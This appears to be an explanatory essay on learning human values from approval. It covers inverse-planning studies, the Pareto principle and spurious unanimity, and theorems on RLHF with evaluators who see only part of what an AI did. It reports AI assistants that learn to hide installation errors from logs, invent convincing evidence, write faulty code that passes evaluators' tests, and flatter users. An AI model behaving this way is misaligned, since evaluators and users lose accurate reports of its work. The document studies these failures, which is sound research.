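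Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same episode in their own words, and another 31 to explain one in which the walker ends up at a doughnut shop. In both cases, the program's three leading kinds of explanation matched people's, and explanations involving false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above those involving temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that he really preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought he did. The margin of error was 7 points, so people in general might be evenly split, but far fewer would be expected to pick the café if they simply counted his choices.

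The comparison shows that the program reasons somewhat like people do. It can't show that either is right, because the walker is a drawing and has no real preferences to check against. The researchers call for a better standard than human guesses.

### Opposite values behind one choice

The program succeeds partly because its designers listed in advance the kinds of mistake a walker can make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such a list. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money.

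Perhaps Alice wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his manner that he holds the tens. In the second case her values and her beliefs are both the opposite of what they are in the first, so she acts the same way. We might learn more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

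Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough to identify their values. They describe a person as a set of values plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns those values into actions, including any irrationality and bias. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any set of values is compatible with that behaviour, because the planner could ignore the values and simply output the behaviour. Someone trying to help this person therefore can't rule out values by which the help would fall badly short. In the worst case, the shortfall is at least half of the largest one possible.

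Scientists often deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of both the values and the planner. Three absurd explanations then do very well:

- The person wants nothing and acts as she does for no reason.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
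- She hates everything she does, and chooses it because she always picks the worst option.

Each takes hardly any more code than the behaviour itself. Simplicity also does little to distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that reverses them, because adding two minus signs turns the first into the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation must be more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is, for example, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational. This part is a conjecture and is less convincing. Disagreement shows that the true explanation is hard to find, but the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might still have to contain something like her goals and her reasoning, in which case the absurd explanations would be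 slightly longer than the true one. The mirror-image explanation is harder to dismiss, because a few extra symbols are a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or dreads it.

Savage's result and this one are compatible, because Savage assumes that people choose the option with the highest expected value by their own standards. That assumption rules out the mirror image, in which a person consistently acts against her own values. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative* and argue that observing behaviour can't establish them. People rely on them whenever they interpret each other. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann grant in a footnote that we could work out a human Alice's motives by watching her play other hands. The perceived-world reading therefore requires both evidence about what the approver believed and an assumption about how her beliefs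 and values lead to a choice. In Anna's case, assuming that she was trying to get well is hardly controversial.

### Two men agree to a duel

When several people approve the same thing, their agreement can hide the same kind of difference. Economists often rely on the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option is better for society. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) challenges this principle with the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each man gives winning a value of 1, no duel 0 and losing −5. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win.

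Each man thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so he values the duel at 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 and prefers it to going home. But their chances can't add up to 170 per cent, so at least one of them is badly wrong. A man needs a chance of more than five in six for the duel to be worth fighting, and they can't both have that. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would value the duel at −2. Whatever odds they agreed on, their two expected values would add up to −4.

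The Pareto principle still ranks the duel above no duel, because both men prefer it. On the perceived-world reading, however, each man approved a different duel, one that he would probably win. On the actual-world reading, they approved the same duel, including the death of whichever man loses. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

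Mongin, whose paper had circulated since 1997, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike their country's traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing anything important. Mongin argues that a policy-maker needs a reason to prefer the bridge, and that even a unanimous preference isn't a reason by itself. The policy-maker must therefore look at the people's own reasons, which conflict.

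Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain about anything. In a second version of the example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both think the package is worth having. This version is less persuasive, because many compromises bring together people who want different parts of a package. Also, nobody here will find out later that they approved something they didn't expect, as at least one group will in the first version.

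### Restricting the Pareto principle

Economists have proposed several ways to keep the Pareto principle without endorsing the duel. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that a society following this rule must base its values on a weighted sum of its members' values, and its probabilities on a weighted sum of their probabilities. If the two duellists have equal weight, society gives the first man a 50 per cent chance of winning and the duel a value of −4, so it ranks the duel below no duel.

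*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a different restriction, proposed by Danan and colleagues in 2016, under which society respects unanimity only when people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. In *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Billot and Qu respect unanimity only when it rests on beliefs that society can consider reasonable.

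People who agree about the probabilities can still be wrong. Mongin considered respecting unanimity only when people agree on both probabilities and values, but found that this problem remains. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and estimate the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Both happen to draw white, so each thinks the other probably drew black and puts the chance at 10 per cent. An observer who knows the set-up and hears both answers can work out that both drew white, so the number is two and certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the 2004 restriction: it can commit society to a choice that everyone would reject after pooling what they know.

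A more permissive test comes from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept a unanimous preference if there is some single belief that would lead everyone involved to prefer the option, even if nobody actually holds that belief. Their examples show how it works:

| Agreement | Beliefs | Could one shared belief justify it for both? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year | Ann thinks the chance is 2/3, Bill 1/3 | No |
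| Barry puts $1 million into Agnes's company for half the profit, which will be $10 million if it succeeds | Agnes thinks the chance of success is 0.9, Barry 0.3 | Yes |

Agnes and Barry disagree as much as any gamblers, but both would still want their deal if they shared either one's belief, because it spreads a risk that Agnes isn't willing to bear alone. The duel fails the test because no single belief gives both men more than a five-in-six chance.

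The test is easy to pass if someone adds a far-fetched possibility. Suppose Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and are considering putting them into a joint project. The project pays 3 units to Abigail alone in one situation, 3 to Bart alone in a second, and 4 to each of them in a third. Abigail is certain of the first situation and Bart of the second. Neither thinks the third is possible, but the project passes because a belief that gives all three equal chances would justify it for both. A rival test, by the economists Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, allows only beliefs that lie between those people actually hold, and this project would fail it. Gilboa and colleagues defend their own test by replying that if at least one of the two must be wrong, both may be.

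### The case for respecting the choice

Duffie sees no good reason to override any of these agreements as long as they harm nobody else. That includes trades between investors who know that they are trading only because their beliefs differ, and that they can't both expect to gain under the same probabilities. A person's probabilities and values are both part of her preferences, and a regulator who looks only at her choices can't separate them. For example, one duellist's acceptance also fits a man who thinks the odds are even but gives winning a value of 1.7 and losing a value of only −1.5. He would be reckless about death rather than overconfident, and would have made no mistake.

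This is a serious difficulty for a regulator, but it doesn't show that beliefs and values are alike. A belief about who will win the duel can be false, whereas a liking for apples can't. The duellists could also tell us what odds they expect. Duffie's argument is more convincing about permission than about endorsement. Each man may have permitted the other to shoot at him and, as Taylor would hold, may have chosen autonomously despite his false belief. A bystander might then have no right to interfere, but he would still have no reason to say that the duel was good for both of them.

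Crès and Tvede (2018) argue in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* that a consistent regulator can't ban bets like Ann and Bill's. They propose that a regulator should allow any trade between people who have the same beliefs, should allow several such trades to take place side by side, and should not ban one of two unrelated trades after allowing both together. They prove that only a regulator who allows every trade that all the traders want can meet all three conditions.

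The proof works by regrouping people who trade with each other. Cai will have $2 if oil is expensive and 10 cents if it is cheap, and Djal faces the opposite risk. Cai shares Ann's beliefs about oil, and Djal shares Bill's. The regulator must therefore let Ann insure Cai against cheap oil and let Bill insure Djal against expensive oil. These trades would leave each of the four with the same money as if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. By the third condition, the regulator must allow Ann and Bill's bet even if Cai and Djal are absent.

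That condition is the questionable one. When Cai is present, Ann takes on a risk that he needs to get rid of. When she bets with Bill alone, they each start with a safe dollar and one of them will lose it. A regulator could therefore reasonably treat the two cases differently, even though Ann's gains and losses are the same in both.

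## Mathematical results on learning from evaluators who see only part

A developer who trains an AI system on human feedback knows both what each evaluator chose and what they saw before choosing, while a regulator who watches Ann and Bill bet on oil sees only their choices. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF learns from evaluators who see only part of an AI system's work, and what a developer could learn by taking the evaluators' beliefs into account.

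Evaluators often see only part of what an AI assistant does. The assistant may search the web, run commands and edit files out of sight, while the user rates only the final reply. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games (2026)* argues that as tasks become more complex, checking everything an agent did takes too much effort, so evaluators rely on partial evidence.

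### Events, observations and beliefs

Let *s* be a course of events, meaning everything that happens while the agent works. Its *return*, G(s), is its total value by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each course of events that could have produced it. The *belief matrix* B contains these probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each course of events.

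Given her beliefs, the evaluator judges an observation by the expected return of the events that might have produced it. Multiplying the matrix B by the list of returns G gives this estimate for every observation, and (B·G)(o) is the estimate for observation o.

When she compares two observations, o and o′, she chooses the first with probability

σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

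The number β measures how reliably she picks the option that looks better to her. With β = 1, this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, except that theirs uses the value of the events themselves. The two versions agree when the evaluator sees everything. In that case, enough comparisons determine the return of every course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

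When she sees only part, each reading of approval becomes a different rule for using her choices.

Standard RLHF follows the actual-world reading because it credits the events that occurred. If the same events always produce the same observation o, then with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF gives each course of events the value (B·G)(o), which we can call its *apparent return*. The agent then learns the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average apparent return, even if another policy has a higher average return.

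Belief-aware learning follows the perceived-world reading. The developer supplies the matrix B, which describes the evaluator's beliefs about what happened, and looks for returns that would explain her choices given those beliefs. A favourable choice then counts towards each event she thought might have happened, in proportion to how likely she thought it was.

The process reading gives the right answer for an ideal evaluator. Lang and colleagues show that if she knows the agent's policy exactly, understands how the environment responds to the agent, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, her average estimate equals the policy's true average return. She may still misjudge particular runs, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel out. She could even judge the policy correctly without seeing any results, by calculating its average return. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic,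 and nobody knows the policy of a large neural network in such detail.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return falls short. Averaging these errors over everything a policy might bring about gives two numbers for the policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two ways in which one policy can be worse than another:

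- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the other policy and also looks better to the evaluator.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the other policy but a lower average return.

Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but it takes time or effort away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

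Their main result about standard RLHF, Theorem 4.5, assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. If one policy is truly best but doesn't look best to the evaluator, and another looks best but isn't, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the first.

The reason is short. For any policy,

average apparent return = average return + average overestimation − average underestimation.

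The second policy has a higher apparent return than the first but a lower true return. This difference must come from the two error terms, so the second policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation. It therefore shows deceptive inflation (more overestimation with a higher apparent return), overjustification (less underestimation with a lower true return), or both.

The theorem concerns the policies that training would reach with unlimited feedback, so an agent whose training ends early may behave differently. It does not give the size of the loss. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best policy looks better than it is, so overestimation doesn't prove that anything went wrong. They also construct cases in which training picks an inferior policy that is better than it looks.

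### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant first installs drivers for a graphics card, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. It can also set the installation command to discard error messages, so a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log.

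Installing the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the errors, because the evaluator also dislikes the hiding. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values this log at −2.

Suppose that half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed. The assistant's three main options then compare as follows.

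| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks best to the evaluator, so standard RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator overestimates the return by 1.5 on average. She scores a visible failure at −4 but a hidden one at −2. Hiding errors would stop scoring higher only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a log showing only the drivers concealed a failure.

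Greater suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. Suppose also that the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a log showing only the drivers conceals a failure. She then values that log at −4.4, and stopping always produces it. Trying CUDA and logging the errors has an average return of −2.5, both in fact and in her estimate, and it looks better to her than either alternative. Standard RLHF therefore teaches the assistant overjustification, which here means attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

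No level of suspicion on the evaluator's part would lead standard RLHF to the right policy here. A hidden attempt that fails produces the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds produces a much better log, so hiding looks better than stopping whenever CUDA has any chance of working. With these values, an attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. Below that rate, an agent trained with standard RLHF still makes the attempt, and the evaluator's beliefs determine only whether it hides the errors.

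A second example reverses the problem, because silence can mean success. The assistant has installed Python, a programming language, and can add a package called NumPy. Ordinary logging reports only errors, so the log is the same whether the assistant installed NumPy or never tried. The assistant can instead produce a long report that proves success but annoys the evaluator. Success scores 5, failure scores −1, and the long report subtracts 1. If half of all attempts succeed, the best policy is to try with ordinary logging, which scores 2 on average. But if the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, the assistant can easily score well by doing nothing. If she is only 10 per cent sure, it does better by producing the long report.

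### Supplying the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and colleagues then tested whether belief-aware learning would do better. They simulated an evaluator, calculated the exact probability of each choice for all 28 pairs of possible event sequences, and trained both kinds of learner on the results. Each learner's final policy was the same in all ten training runs.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Best policy | Standard RLHF learned to | Belief-aware learning learned to |
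|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure that silence hides a failure | Try, log errors | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure that silence hides a failure | Stop | Try, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure that silence means success | Try, ordinary log | Skip NumPy | Try, ordinary log |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure that silence means success | Try, ordinary log | Try, long report | Try, ordinary log |

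Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. This is only a proof of concept, since the learner received the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. Belief-aware learning still failed in the first case, because knowing those beliefs doesn't always provide enough information to find the best policy.

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant included the instruction to discard errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value she gives to these two kinds of success. If a learner happens to assign the higher value to success with the instruction, it will teach the assistant to use the instruction, and the assistant will then hide its failures too. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck.

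### Values that no feedback can separate

A case with a single step shows the gap more clearly. An assistant either completes a job cleanly or completes it with errors that it hides. Both look the same to the evaluator, and on seeing a completed job she gives a clean success a probability of 0.8 and a success with hidden errors a probability of 0.2. The developer knows these beliefs exactly. Two very different sets of values lead to the same estimate:

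| | Clean success | Success with hidden errors | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of values | 10 | −5 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Second set of values | 6 | 11 | 4.8 + 2.2 = 7 |

An evaluator with the first set of values wants the assistant to avoid hidden errors, and one with the second wants it to seek them out. Both value a completed job at 7, so they make each choice with the same probability, and no number of comparisons can show the developer which set an evaluator holds. Any pair of values on the line 0.8 × clean + 0.2 × hidden = 7 would produce the same probabilities.

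We get from the first set to the second by subtracting 4 from the value of a clean success and adding 16 to the other value. The evaluator doesn't notice the change because 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 16 = 0. Mathematicians call the set of all changes that B turns into zero the *kernel* of B, written ker B.

For tasks with several steps, Lang and colleagues assume that the return of a course of events is the sum of the values of its states, with later states possibly counting for less. This adds a restriction, because some changes to the returns can't arise from any assignment of values to states. The changes that can arise form the set im Γ, where Γ is the operation that adds up the state values.

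Theorem 5.2 combines the two conditions. Suppose the developer knows B and β and has unlimited comparisons. Then a return function fits the evaluator's choices if and only if it equals the true one plus an element of both ker B and im Γ, plus a constant. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of ker B and im Γ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the return function up to a constant.

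This explains why belief-aware learning did well on NumPy. The evaluator can't tell a quiet success from no attempt, but she can tell for certain what happened in the other logs. Comparisons between those logs, together with the rule that state values add up, determine the value of stopping after Python. Combining that value with her estimate for the uncertain log gives the value of a quiet success. No similar calculation separates the two kinds of CUDA success.

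The perceived-world reading didn't establish which of Alice's beliefs about Brian mattered to her. Theorem 5.2 shows when further choices would answer a question of this kind. It also means that belief-aware learning isn't automatically safer than standard RLHF. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour.

### Slightly wrong beliefs

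No developer will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity and the developer's version of B is close enough to the true one, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the error in B. The multiplier depends on how well the evaluator's different beliefs separate the things she values.

Extending the one-step case shows why. Suppose the evaluator has the first set of values, 10 and −5, and sometimes sees a second kind of report, which makes her think there is a 50% chance of hidden errors, so she values it at 2.5. If we fix the scale by giving an obvious failure a value of zero, we can recover 10 and −5 from the estimates 7 and 2.5.

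If the developer thinks the second report leaves her 45 per cent sure of a clean success, when she is actually 50 per cent sure, the inferred values become about 9.6 and −3.3, so hidden errors still count as bad. But if the second report had barely changed her mind and left her 75 per cent sure, she would value it at 6.25. A developer who thought she was 70 per cent sure would then infer values of 8.5 and 1, and the assistant would learn that hidden errors are mildly good.

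The theorem is therefore most useful when evaluators see the same feature presented in quite different ways. A developer who shows them only polished final reports may face no formal ambiguity and still get the sign of an important value wrong.

### Beliefs about features

Someone reading a program is likely to think that it is simple, seems valid and has no obvious security flaw. People don't assign probabilities to complete histories of a computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of *features*. Each course of events has some amount of each feature, and the evaluator gives each feature a value. The return is the sum of amount times value over all features. Her score for an observation is the same sum, using the amounts she *believes* are present.

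This also covers mistakes that don't come from a blocked view. An evaluator may read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct, in which case her beliefs about the amounts are wrong.

If a developer knows which features matter, a few judgements can reveal how much the evaluator values each one. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child scores four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4 based on four features. The developer knows how much of each feature she perceives in each story, which gives four equations with four unknowns. Solving them shows that she likes unusual storytelling (2) and scariness (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

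In another example, an evaluator scores four programs, and the relevant features are security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program has a security flaw that she misses. She believes none of the four has one, so her scores contain no information about how much she would mind a security flaw. A return function that rewards security flaws fits her feedback as well as the true one does.

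Adding a fifth program with a flaw that she notices solves the problem. Suppose she values valid code at 4 and a security flaw at −10. She scores the program with the flaw she noticed at −6 and the one with the flaw she missed at 4. A learner that is given what she noticed can infer that a flaw lowers the score by 10 points, even though she missed the other flaw. A learner that attributes her scores to the programs' actual features has one score of −6 and one of 4 for valid but flawed code. If it averages them, it estimates that a flaw lowers the score by only 5 points.

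Before the fifth program arrived, that second learner would have inferred that security flaws carry no penalty, because the flawed program received full marks. The belief-aware learner could not have determined the penalty. That is an improvement only if the developer then treats the unknown penalty with caution and doesn't let the learner pick any value that fits.

Lang and Forré call a *belief model* complete when it leaves no ambiguity. By their Theorem 2.11, a model is complete if adding and subtracting multiples of the feature combinations the evaluator believed she saw can produce the features of every possible course of events. To meet this condition, she doesn't have to be right about every observation, but if a bad feature can ever occur, she must believe at least once that she has seen it. When no evaluator could recognise a certain kind of flaw, evaluators' feedback alone can't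 show how much they would mind it.

Assumptions about an evaluator's values can sometimes resolve ambiguity that her feedback leaves. In an example based on the robot hand, an evaluator watches a hand and a button on a small grid from below, so she can't distinguish some positions from their mirror images. Her feedback is compatible with returns that reward a button press in one position and penalise it equally in the mirror image. If the developer assumes that she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, the ambiguity disappears. The assumption is sensible, but her feedback couldn't have established it. Armstrong and Mindermann think we can't avoid normative assumptions of this kind.

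### When the true belief model is unknown

A developer usually won't have a list of the features an evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré show that a substitute belief model can work if it *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true model can. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, but if it is complete, only the true return function fits the feedback (Theorem 3.2).

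Lang and Forré suggest, tentatively, that the internal activity of a large AI model could serve as the substitute's list of features. The procedure would have three steps:

1. Give one version of the model the evaluator's observations, and arrange for it to misunderstand them as she does.
2. Fit a simple scoring rule to that version's internal activity, so that it predicts her feedback.
3. Give a fully capable version the complete record of what the agent did, and apply the same scoring rule to its internal activity.

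The first step is the hardest. If the evaluator's view leaves something out, such as the error messages in a log, the developer can show the model the same incomplete log. If she sees everything but doesn't understand it, the model has to miss what she misses. Lang and Forré suggest telling it to think like a typical evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. But a model can represent a fact internally while its answers contradict it, so a model that only answers like the evaluator might still represent the security flaw she missed. The scoring rule could then attach her approval to the flaw, which would return the developer to the actual-world reading.

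The theorem also requires the substitute to cover the true model exactly. In practice the fit would be only approximate, and Lang and Forré leave that case to future work.

### The limits of collecting more comparisons

The results so far assume unlimited feedback. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive guarantees for a limited number of comparisons. Their learner doesn't know the true state of its surroundings. It first estimates how states change and what observations they produce, using records of actions and observations. It then uses this estimate to work out what a good Bayesian reasoner would believe at each step, and fits the evaluator's values to her comparisons.

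Their main theorem limits how wrong the inferred values can be. If we leave out constants and minor terms, the limit has the form

√(d/N) + √ε,

where *d* is the number of features, *N* is the number of comparisons and *ε* is the average error in the reconstructed beliefs. More comparisons reduce the first term but not the second. With one feature and a belief error of 0.01, for example, the second term is 0.1, and 100 comparisons bring the first term down to 0.1 as well. Another 300 comparisons would halve the first term and leave the second where it was. To halve the second term, the developer would have to cut the belief error to a quarter.

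The formula gives an upper limit, so actual errors may be smaller, as they were in Zolnouri and Cayci's simulations. The constants can also be very large. For example, if two courses of events can differ in value by up to ten points, one factor in the limit is about 22,000.

Errors in the reconstructed beliefs could also build up from one step to the next. Zolnouri and Cayci rule this out by assuming that the environment is random enough for the influence of its earlier states to fade. For instance, if observations from any two states overlap by at least half, the next states must overlap by more than 60 per cent, whichever states the system started from. Many computer tasks don't meet this condition. A broken installation normally stays broken until someone repairs it, so the guarantee doesn't cover the CUDA example. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition is too strict for nearly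 deterministic environments.

For mistaken approval, the theorem's most important assumption is that the evaluator's choices follow the *correct* Bayesian beliefs. Only the learner makes mistakes, because its model of the world is imperfect. The last part of the proof depends only on how far the learner's reconstructed beliefs are from the beliefs behind the choices, so it could probably be adapted to an evaluator who misreads what she sees. But someone would then have to show that the learner had reconstructed her misreading accurately, which would require a better model of her as well as of the computer.

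### Beliefs about what the agent will do next

An evaluator may understand everything in a clip and still be wrong about what would follow. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer route away from it. The short route is better for a perfect driver. If the evaluator prefers that route because she expects the car to drive perfectly after training, but the car turns out less capable, training on her preference may lead it to drive off the cliff.

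Dandekar and colleagues therefore propose a formula in which the evaluator's choice depends on how she expects the agent to behave. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a position from which the agent will either win or lose one point. If she thinks the agent will win 80 per cent of the time, she values the risky action at 0.6. If it will win only 30 per cent of the time, the action is worth −0.4, and she has overvalued it because she misjudged the agent rather than the clip.

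Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should have accurate beliefs about what the agent will be able to do after training, rather than judge each action by what a perfect agent could make of it. They prove a limit on the loss a mistaken belief can cause. In their study with people, simple interventions changed participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities and significantly shifted their preferences.

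This complicates the perceived-world reading, because a developer interpreting a choice may need to know both what the evaluator thought had happened and what she expected to happen later. Her choice is partly a judgement of the agent, so it is closer to the process reading than it would be if she were only comparing two clips.

### What the theorems assume and leave out

The evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model is more orderly than a real person. She has one fixed set of values, averages over every possible explanation of what she sees, and makes choices that are random only in the limited way β describes. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as in the model. The annotator who kept changing the score for the same reply to "Hello" may have had no stable return function for a learner to find.

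Their model also leaves out agents that report on their own work. In the model, the agent can change what the evaluator sees only by changing the state of the world. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures her that they are growing when they are not. The omission is serious because assistants tell users about their work all the time, and because most of the philosophical and legal cases begin with one person telling another something false.

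The theorems also don't explain how the developer would learn B. The developer can't infer it from choices alone, and would have to ask evaluators what they think happened, test what they notice, or show some of them the full record and compare their judgements. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. They also suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what it did, though this helps only if its answers are reliable.

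Permission doesn't appear in the mathematics. G describes what an evaluator values and B what she believes, but neither includes what she has allowed anyone to do. A developer could give unauthorised actions a low return, but that would represent only the evaluator's dislike of them, and people can be pleased with the results of things they never permitted, as Jane might have been with Bill. Two users might value a working copy of CUDA equally and make identical comparisons, even though one has told the assistant to install it and the other has only asked what it is for. An assistant that had learned G perfectly would know that the second user would be glad to have the software, but it would still need to ask her before installing it.

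## Studies of AI systems trained or authorised by mistaken approval

The mathematical models predict that an AI system trained on ratings from people who see too little can learn to look better without improving. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train language models that are small by today's standards, and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after the training.

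### Higher approval without better answers

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced the work.

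Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in a standard collection. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on two or three simple tests each.

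| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. Approval therefore moved 11.2 points further ahead of correctness, which fits what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

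The evaluators kept trying after training. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds against 540). The trained question-answering models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether each output was correct, so we know what the evaluators meant to approve. An evaluator who accepted a faulty program was endorsing a working one, as the perceived-world reading implies.

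### A second look at the experiment

The cause of the rise in approval is less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages short during training. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could judge whether an argument sounded right but could not check it.

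Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell.

The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information, and point out that the paper never mentions the missing text.

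This criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. A model that can't find the right answer and is rewarded only for sounding right can learn only to sound right, and developers would normally try to avoid that situation. But Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three models and did not repeat the study with people. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this affected the results. The original evaluators approved more wrong answers after model training, and the experiment is still a fair illustration of what can happen when approval depends on a small part of the evidence.

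*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. On a set of shopping conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April because the updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

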